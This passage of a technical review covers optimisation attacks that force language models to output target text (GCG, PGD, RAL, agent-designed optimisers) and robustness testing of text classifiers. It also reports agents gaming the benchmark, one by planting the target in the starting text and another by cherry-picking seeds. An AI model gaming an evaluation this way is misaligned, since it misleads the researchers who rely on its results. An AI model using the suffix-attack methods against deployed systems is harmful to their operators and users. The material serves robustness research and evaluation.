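| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.76 | 8.66 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |

PGD and GCG perform about equally well. PGD reaches the lower loss on two models and GCG on three, and the differences are small compared with the variation between targets. The genetic algorithm does far worse on every model, the opposite of its result on short image prompts. A likely reason is that a random mutation has to find a useful token among tens of thousands, while the 2023 attack on image prompts chose among fewer than a hundred characters.

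These losses are easier to judge as probabilities. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the ten tokens, but the values are too low for a sum and look like averages per token. If they are averages, a loss of 4.43 means a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 10.51 means about 1 in 37,000. Neither method comes close to producing the target on a typical run.

The experiment tests one version of each method, mostly with default settings, and removes parts that serve a particular application. For PGD, this meant weighting every target token equally, whereas the original gives the first token five times as much weight as the others. According to the paper, a method with a high loss on this task may do well on the task it was built for.

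Results vary widely among relaxation methods, which a comparison of families would hide. GBDA and PEZ do badly here, as they did in TROPT's benchmark, but PGD matches GCG, as does ADC, the dense-to-sparse method, with a loss of 4.47. MAC does better than GCG in both benchmarks. GCG++, a variant of GCG from the paper that introduced PAL, does worse than GCG, with a loss of 6.83, so small changes to GCG do not improve it everywhere.

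### What tuning is worth

*Claudini* also tuned 25 of the baselines with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically. Each method had 100 trials on Qwen 2.5 7B. Tuning lowered GCG's average held-out loss from 4.43 to 3.26 and MAC's from 3.85 to 2.74. Tuned GCG therefore did better than MAC with default settings. The best tuned baseline was I-GCG, with a loss of 2.51.

Tuning can improve an algorithm's results by more than the gap between two algorithms, so a ranking of untuned algorithms depends partly on how well their default settings suit the task. The held-out results include tuned versions of only 12 baselines, and neither PGD nor the genetic algorithm is among them. It is therefore unknown whether PGD would still match GCG after tuning.

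### Optimisers designed by an agent

In the main experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of all the baselines. It then repeated a simple loop:

1. Read the existing methods and their losses.
2. Write a new optimiser.
3. Run it on five training targets within the FLOP limit.
4. Use the result to plan the next attempt.

The agent made 100 attempts. The researchers moved it from Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 2 7B and then to Gemma 7B when progress slowed. They kept the other two models for the final test.

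| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |

Both versions beat the best tuned baseline on average across the five models, and also on the two models the agent never worked with. They do worse than tuned GCG on Llama 2 7B, even though the agent spent 44 of its attempts on that model. An older method can therefore be the better choice for a particular model even if its average is worse.

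The winning designs combine ADC with LSGM, a way of rescaling gradients. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a copy of its input. LSGM multiplies the gradient at the normalisation layers by a number below 1, so a larger share of the total gradient comes from the path that skips the layer. One of the strongest versions also works on 6 relaxed solutions in parallel instead of ADC's 16, which leaves compute for more steps. A second agent, running on Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination.

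The agent also tried the gradient rescaling with PGD, got a loss of 8.66, and dropped the idea without adjusting any settings. ADC with rescaling reached 0.54 only after seven further variants that changed the settings, so the difference in loss is not evidence that PGD is a worse basis.

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. When the agent started with only GCG, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all the baselines. The more original ideas were ways to escape poor solutions, such as replacing some tokens at random when the loss stopped falling.

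Some of the agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. One running on GPT-5.5 noticed that the 15-token input was longer than the 10-token target and put the target into the starting text. This gave a held-out loss of 0.04, lower than any real optimiser achieved, and the researchers excluded it. In another experiment, an agent tried many random seeds and started new runs from the best earlier text. Its training loss fell, but the method did not improve on new inputs.

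Such shortcuts can also be accidental. A run that starts from an earlier run's result uses the compute of both, and picking the best of ten seeds uses the compute of ten runs. A fair comparison counts all of that compute and gives every method the same kind of starting text.

### What RAL's result says about gradients

RAL's mean rank in TROPT's benchmark is within half a place of GCG's, well below the critical difference. Both methods test about 256,000 candidates at equal compute, but RAL's smaller batches let it change the text far more often. GCG takes the best of 512 candidates 500 times, while RAL takes the best of 32 about 8,000 times.

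If 1% of random swaps lower the loss, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 27% of the time, so RAL would make about 2,200 improvements. GCG can make at most 500, so to reach the same loss, its improvements would have to be more than four times as large on average. Choosing from a larger batch accounts for part of that difference, and the gradient's shortlist may account for the rest, but the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

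PAL is a closer match for RAL, because RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. PAL's mean rank is about two places better than RAL's, which is more than the critical difference. This is evidence that gradients help, although PAL also tests more candidates per step (128, against 32 for RAL).

RandomToken is a poor baseline for measuring how much the gradient helps. It draws a completely new suffix at every iteration, so it cannot build on an edit that helped. A gap between GCG and RandomToken therefore reflects the benefit of keeping good edits as well as the benefit of the gradient.

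In *Claudini*, no gradient-free method reaches a loss close to GCG's. The genetic algorithm does best of the four, and the other three have losses between 12.3 and 15.7. *Claudini* does not include RAL as a baseline, and the gradient-free methods it tests also differ from GCG in ways other than their lack of gradients. Gradients may also matter more on this task, since few swaps are likely to make a model produce a string of unrelated tokens.

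Computing gradients takes less than 1% of the compute in a typical GCG run, so skipping them saves very little. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a version of GCG that predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass, and the same limit applies to its savings.

Running GCG with RAL's batch size of 32 would test almost directly whether the gradient helps, since GCG could then take about 7,400 steps with the same compute, 8% fewer than RAL. Until someone runs that test, RAL's result is mainly useful to testers who cannot get gradients. They still need the model's probabilities for the target tokens, because RAL ranks its candidates by the same loss as GCG.

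## Checking a result and retesting a hardened model

A search may find no adversarial edit because none exists or because the search was poor. Hou and colleagues attacked two film-review classifiers, one built on BERT and one on ALBERT, using HotFlip and TextGrad with candidates from the same source. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of reviews with BERT and 18.4% with ALBERT, which made ALBERT look far more robust. TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% with each, so a tester who had run only HotFlip would have greatly overestimated ALBERT's robustness.

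### Checks on a failed search

The first check, which takes the least computation, is to draw permitted edits at random and run the model on each, using as many queries as the search did. If random edits change the label about as often as the optimiser's, the optimiser is adding nothing and probably has a fault. If neither method finds an edit that changes the label, the random draws still limit how common such edits can be. When 2,000 random texts all keep the correct label, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of the permitted texts change it. For the 20-word review with at most two edits, up to 28 of the 19,201 permitted texts could still change the label.

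A report should say which part of the baseline is random. Yoo and colleagues' random baseline tries words in random order but still picks the best substitute for each. On film reviews with WordNet substitutes and BERT, it succeeded on 53.4% of texts, compared with 54.0% when words were ranked by deletion. The ranking therefore added almost nothing in that test, but the result does not show how well random substitutes would have done.

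The second check is to repeat the search with several random seeds and count a text as broken if any run finds a valid edit. If each run has a 30% chance of finding one for a given text, three runs all miss it 34% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time. Greedy and beam search are deterministic, so the tester has to change the beam width or the starting text instead of the seed.

The tester then plots the loss curve for the best real text found so far and, for a relaxation, the relaxed loss.

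| Shape of the curve | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | A coding error, a vanishing gradient, or constraints that reject nearly everything | Count the accepted candidates |
| Still falling at the end | Too small a search budget | A longer run |
| Falls, then stays level without success | A poor solution that the search cannot leave | A restart or another optimiser |
| Falls only for the relaxed solution | A rounding gap | A tighter entropy limit or a lower temperature |

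Removing one constraint at a time shows which one limits the search. Under the stricter constraints that Morris and colleagues set, TextFooler succeeded on 10.6% of short film reviews. The success rate was 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity, and 52.9% without the limit on word similarity. The extra successes are useful only for diagnosis, since many of the edits may change the meaning.

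The fourth check is to double the search budget until the success rate stops rising, then loosen the perturbation budget separately. A working search should succeed on nearly every text once it may change most of the words. In Hou and colleagues' tests with BERT, raising the limit from 15% to 30% of the words raised HotFlip's success rate from 39.8% to 60.0% and TextGrad's from 77.7% to 95.8%. HotFlip's gains shrank with each increase in the limit, from 9.9 points to 6.4 and then 3.9, although TextGrad found successful edits for at least another 36% of the texts. A success rate that levels off is therefore weak evidence that no more successful edits exist.

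A second optimiser should come from a different family than the first, because two similar methods can fail for the same reason. Hou and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier trained with ASCC, a defence that perturbs word embeddings during training. GBDA, a gradient-based attack, succeeded on only 27.7% of texts, compared with 67% to 86% on five other defended models. TextFooler, which needs only the model's outputs, succeeded on 83.5% of texts against the same ASCC model, so testing with GBDA alone would have made the defence look more effective than it was.

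Agreement between families of search methods is more reassuring. Under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues, greedy search succeeded on 10.6% of reviews with an average of 27 queries, and genetic search on 12.0% with 4,432. Genetic search used about 160 times as many queries to gain 1.4 percentage points, which suggests there were few other edits to find. Both searches could still have missed the same edits.

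The last check compares the optimiser with exhaustive search on a case small enough to search fully. A 280-character news item has up to 561 × 96 = 53,856 one-character edits, which a model can evaluate in under a minute at a thousand queries a second. Charmer, the character attack that screens positions first, needs 2,481 queries for the same item. Running both on a hundred items shows how often the screening discards a position that would have worked.

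The small case has to allow at least two edits to test greedy search with re-scoring, because with only one edit the search already tries every text and cannot miss anything. The 19,201 versions of the 20-word review are enough to reveal the search's mistakes.

### Edits that change the meaning

People reject many edits that pass automatic similarity checks. Morris and colleagues asked judges whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They propose an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

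The wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because they differ in only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They also showed judges a mix of real and edited reviews and asked which ones a computer had altered. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the judges were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler's edits and 58.8% of the time for edits made under the stricter rules. This second test matters only if the edit has to escape notice.

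For a classifier, the most direct check is to have people label the edited texts. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two of the researchers labelled 200 texts before and after edits that imitate grammatical mistakes. They gave the same answer for 87.5% of the MNLI examples and 88% of the film reviews. For TextGrad's edits, annotators gave the original label only 43.5% of the time. These results are not directly comparable, because the two researchers saw both versions and had helped to design the attack.

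A tester can estimate the rate of valid successes by multiplying the success rate by the share of edits that keep their label. For TextGrad on film reviews with BERT, this gives 93.5% × 43.5%, or about 41%. The estimate is rough, partly because a sample of 100 texts has a margin of error of about ±10 points. It may also understate what the attack could achieve, since a text with an invalid edit may have a valid one that the search never looked for.

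The sample should include some unedited texts, mixed in random order with the edited ones, because people also disagree about the labels of ordinary texts. The original annotators of MNLI agreed about 92% of the time, so some of the disagreement over edited texts is not caused by the edits.

### Token sequences that do not survive as text

A token sequence returned by an optimiser can change after decoding and retokenising, as "jui" and "cy" did in GBDA's results. The edit may then fail on a model that takes text as input.

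Guo and colleagues found that 2% of tokens changed when text was tokenized again. If each token in a 20-token suffix changed independently at that rate, only 67% of suffixes would keep all their original tokens. The new sequence may also be longer than the original and exceed a token budget.

This fault shows up as a low loss on the optimiser's tokens and a higher loss on the retokenised text. The tester should retokenise the whole input, because the first characters of a suffix can merge with the end of the prompt. A program can also run this check during the search and discard any candidate whose tokens change. Ben-Tov and Sharif list this filter among the settings for GCG, MAC, PAL, RAL and GASLITE, but not for HotFlip, PEZ or GBDA. If those three ran without it, some of their losses may be lower than real text could achieve. Even so, they ranked below GCG, MAC, PAL and RAL.

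### A low loss without the intended output

A low loss on a target text does not guarantee that the model will write it. The tester should therefore run the model on the final edited input, with the settings users would have, and compare the output with the target.

This check is still needed even though loss and BLEU correlated closely in the benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif. On embedding models, the optimisers' ranking by loss also correlated at 0.95 with their ranking by top-ten results, for queries the search had not used. Both correlations compare averages for whole methods, so they do not show whether a particular run succeeded.

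### Separating the algorithm from the program

Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG took about 60 minutes to run 500 steps, while nanoGCG, a widely used program, took about 149 minutes for the same number. Over 45 paired runs on Gemma 3 12B, with the same prompts, targets and starting suffixes, the mean final loss was 0.597 for their version and 0.633 for nanoGCG.

The difference of 0.036 is well within chance. The losses had spreads of 0.38 and 0.34, and if these are standard deviations across runs, the difference is about half a standard error. Their version had the lower loss in 25 of the 45 pairs, while two equally good programs would each average 22.5.

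If Ben-Tov and Sharif had stopped both programs after an hour, the difference in speed could still have misled them, because nanoGCG would have completed only about 200 of its 500 steps. Its higher loss would then have looked like a weakness of the algorithm. Testers comparing two programs should first check that they reach similar losses after the same number of steps, and only then compare how long they take.

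If the loss is an average per token, a loss of 0.597 means the model typically gives each target token a probability of about 55%. The model probably writes some of those targets and not others, and we can only find out which by generating the outputs.

### Training on adversarial edits

Adversarial training hardens a model by searching for adversarial edits to its training texts and training it to give the correct output on the edited versions. The search must run on every text, and ideally be repeated as the model changes, so the compute needed per text determines which optimisers are usable.

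Morris and colleagues tried making all the edits before training, which takes less computation. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 edited texts, and the version with stricter rules produced 825. They then trained BERT on the original reviews plus one of the two sets. Averaged over five seeds, neither set made the model significantly more robust. A likely reason is that edits found against the old model are a poor guide to the new model's weaknesses.

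Hou and colleagues instead ran TextGrad during training, with five steps and one restart. For the test, they used 20 steps and up to ten restarts. With 20 draws per step, five steps take as much compute as 300 forward passes. An ordinary training update on the same text takes about three, so each run makes training on that text take about a hundred times as much compute. Genetic search, at several thousand queries per text, would usually take far more.

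The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews after different kinds of training. FreeLB trains on changes to the embeddings instead of real edits, and TRADES balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Unedited texts | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
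| Edits from TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Edits from TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| Edits from TextGrad, with TRADES | 81.5% | 55.9% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 39.4% |

Each model trained on real edits is most accurate against the attack used in its training. The TextFooler-trained model keeps 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler but only 16.0% under TextGrad. BERT-Attack is the most damaging attack on the TextGrad-trained model, reducing its accuracy to 27.6%.

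Hou and colleagues summarise robustness by averaging accuracy over the attacks and a ready-made set of adversarial texts, which gives 41.3% for the TextGrad-trained model. This average overstates robustness, because a text that survives three attacks and fails the fourth is not robust. If a text must survive every attack to count as correct, the model's accuracy is at most 27.6%.

Training with TextGrad also lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by 12.7 points. Part of that drop may come from invalid edits, since training on a review whose meaning has changed teaches the model the wrong label. Hou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

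A retest has to search again on the hardened model, because replaying old edits would make almost any new model look more robust than it is. Hou and colleagues took TextGrad's edits from one ordinary film-review classifier and tried them on another. The edits worked on 50% to 65% of texts, compared with at least 93.5% on the model they were made for.

### Robust text encoders for CLIP

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem of heavy computation when they hardened CLIP's text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains*. Their method, LEAF, trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an edited caption close to the original encoder's embedding of the unedited caption. Systems that use the encoder, such as image generators, then need no retraining.

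Charmer was too slow for this, partly because the number of texts it tries depends on the length of the caption. LEAF uses a simpler search for one-character edits:

1. Put a space in each of 50 random positions and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the one with the highest loss.

Every caption needs 100 evaluations whatever its length, so the program can process a batch of 128 captions in two rounds of 6,400 texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a small CLIP model with each attack for one pass through the data. They measured how accurately each model classified news by topic, without training it on labelled news. Robust accuracy is measured under attack by Charmer, with 20 screened positions and one changed character. The last column extrapolates the measured times to their full training schedule of 18,750 batches.

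| Training attack | Unedited texts | Robust accuracy | Seconds per batch | Full schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 76.7% | 60.2% | 118.2 | 26 days |
| Charmer, 1 position | 76.4% | 60.2% | 15.2 | 3.3 days |
| LEAF, 50 draws | 76.6% | 59.8% | 3.2 | 17 hours |
| LEAF, 20 draws | 76.9% | 58.3% | 1.8 | 10 hours |

A weaker search was good enough for training here, as long as the model was tested with a stronger one. With 50 draws, LEAF resulted in robust accuracy 0.4 points lower than the full Charmer and ran 37 times as fast.

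On a larger model, LEAF raised robust accuracy on news topics from 44.5% to 63.3% against attacks that change one character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained on random edits, which raised robust accuracy by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the search with 50 draws. Random edits therefore gave more than half of the benefit, and without this baseline all of it would have seemed to come from the search.

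The result also depended on which edits were permitted. A one-character change can turn one English word into another, and the encoder learns to treat the two as the same. Without a rule against such edits, accuracy at classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding edits that produce a different English word prevented most of this drop.

### What certified bounds add

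A search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted edit changes the label of a given text. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts correctly, a search breaks 60 of them and a certificate covers 25. The model is then robust on between 25 and 40 texts, and the two methods leave 15 undecided.

The simplest way to certify a result is to try every allowed edit. The news test for CLIP allows only one changed character, so an exhaustive search would replace the 63.3% with an exact figure. For a 280-character item, this would take about 22 times as many queries as Charmer.

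With more edits, a proof has to cover many texts at once. One approach starts from a limit on how much a single-character edit can change the classifier's margin, its lead for the correct label. If the margin is $m$ and no edit to any text can change it by more than $c$, the label is safe for every edit distance $r$ that satisfies

$$r\,c < m$$

If the margin is 1.5 and each edit can lower it by at most 0.6, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.3, so the text is certified for distance 2. At distance 3 the margin could fall below zero, so the method cannot determine whether the prediction would change. The limit must be derived from the structure of the network rather than from the largest change found by a search, because the search may have missed a larger one.

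Interval bound propagation works with ranges instead. Morris and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues used it in 2019 to make models robust to edits within a given distance. For word substitutions, the program first finds the lowest and highest values that each number in the embedding can take across the permitted substitutes. It then computes the range of possible outputs at each layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. A single calculation can cover all 6.7 × 10^20 versions of the 20-word review.

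However, the ranges include combinations of values that no text produces. Suppose a classifier subtracts feature B from feature A and calls a review positive if the result is above 0.35. "Perfect" gives A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, and its only substitute gives A = 0.5 and B = 0.1. The two versions of the review score 0.7 and 0.4, so both are positive. But the ranges also allow A = 0.5 with B = 0.2, which gives 0.3, so the method fails to certify a robust text. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a working edit exists.

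### What to report

Another tester needs the following details to repeat a measurement or judge it:

- **Permitted edits:** the transformation, the source of substitutes, and every constraint with its threshold.
- **Budgets:** the perturbation budget in characters, words or tokens, and the search budget in queries or FLOPs, with restarts and failed attempts included.
- **Seeds:** the number of texts and of runs per text, and whether a text counts as broken after any successful run or by the average.
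- **Baselines:** the results of random edits and of an optimiser from another family, under the same limits. For a hardened model, the report should also name the attack used in training.
- **Validity check:** the share of sampled edits that kept their label, who judged them and what they saw, and whether the final text still worked after retokenisation.
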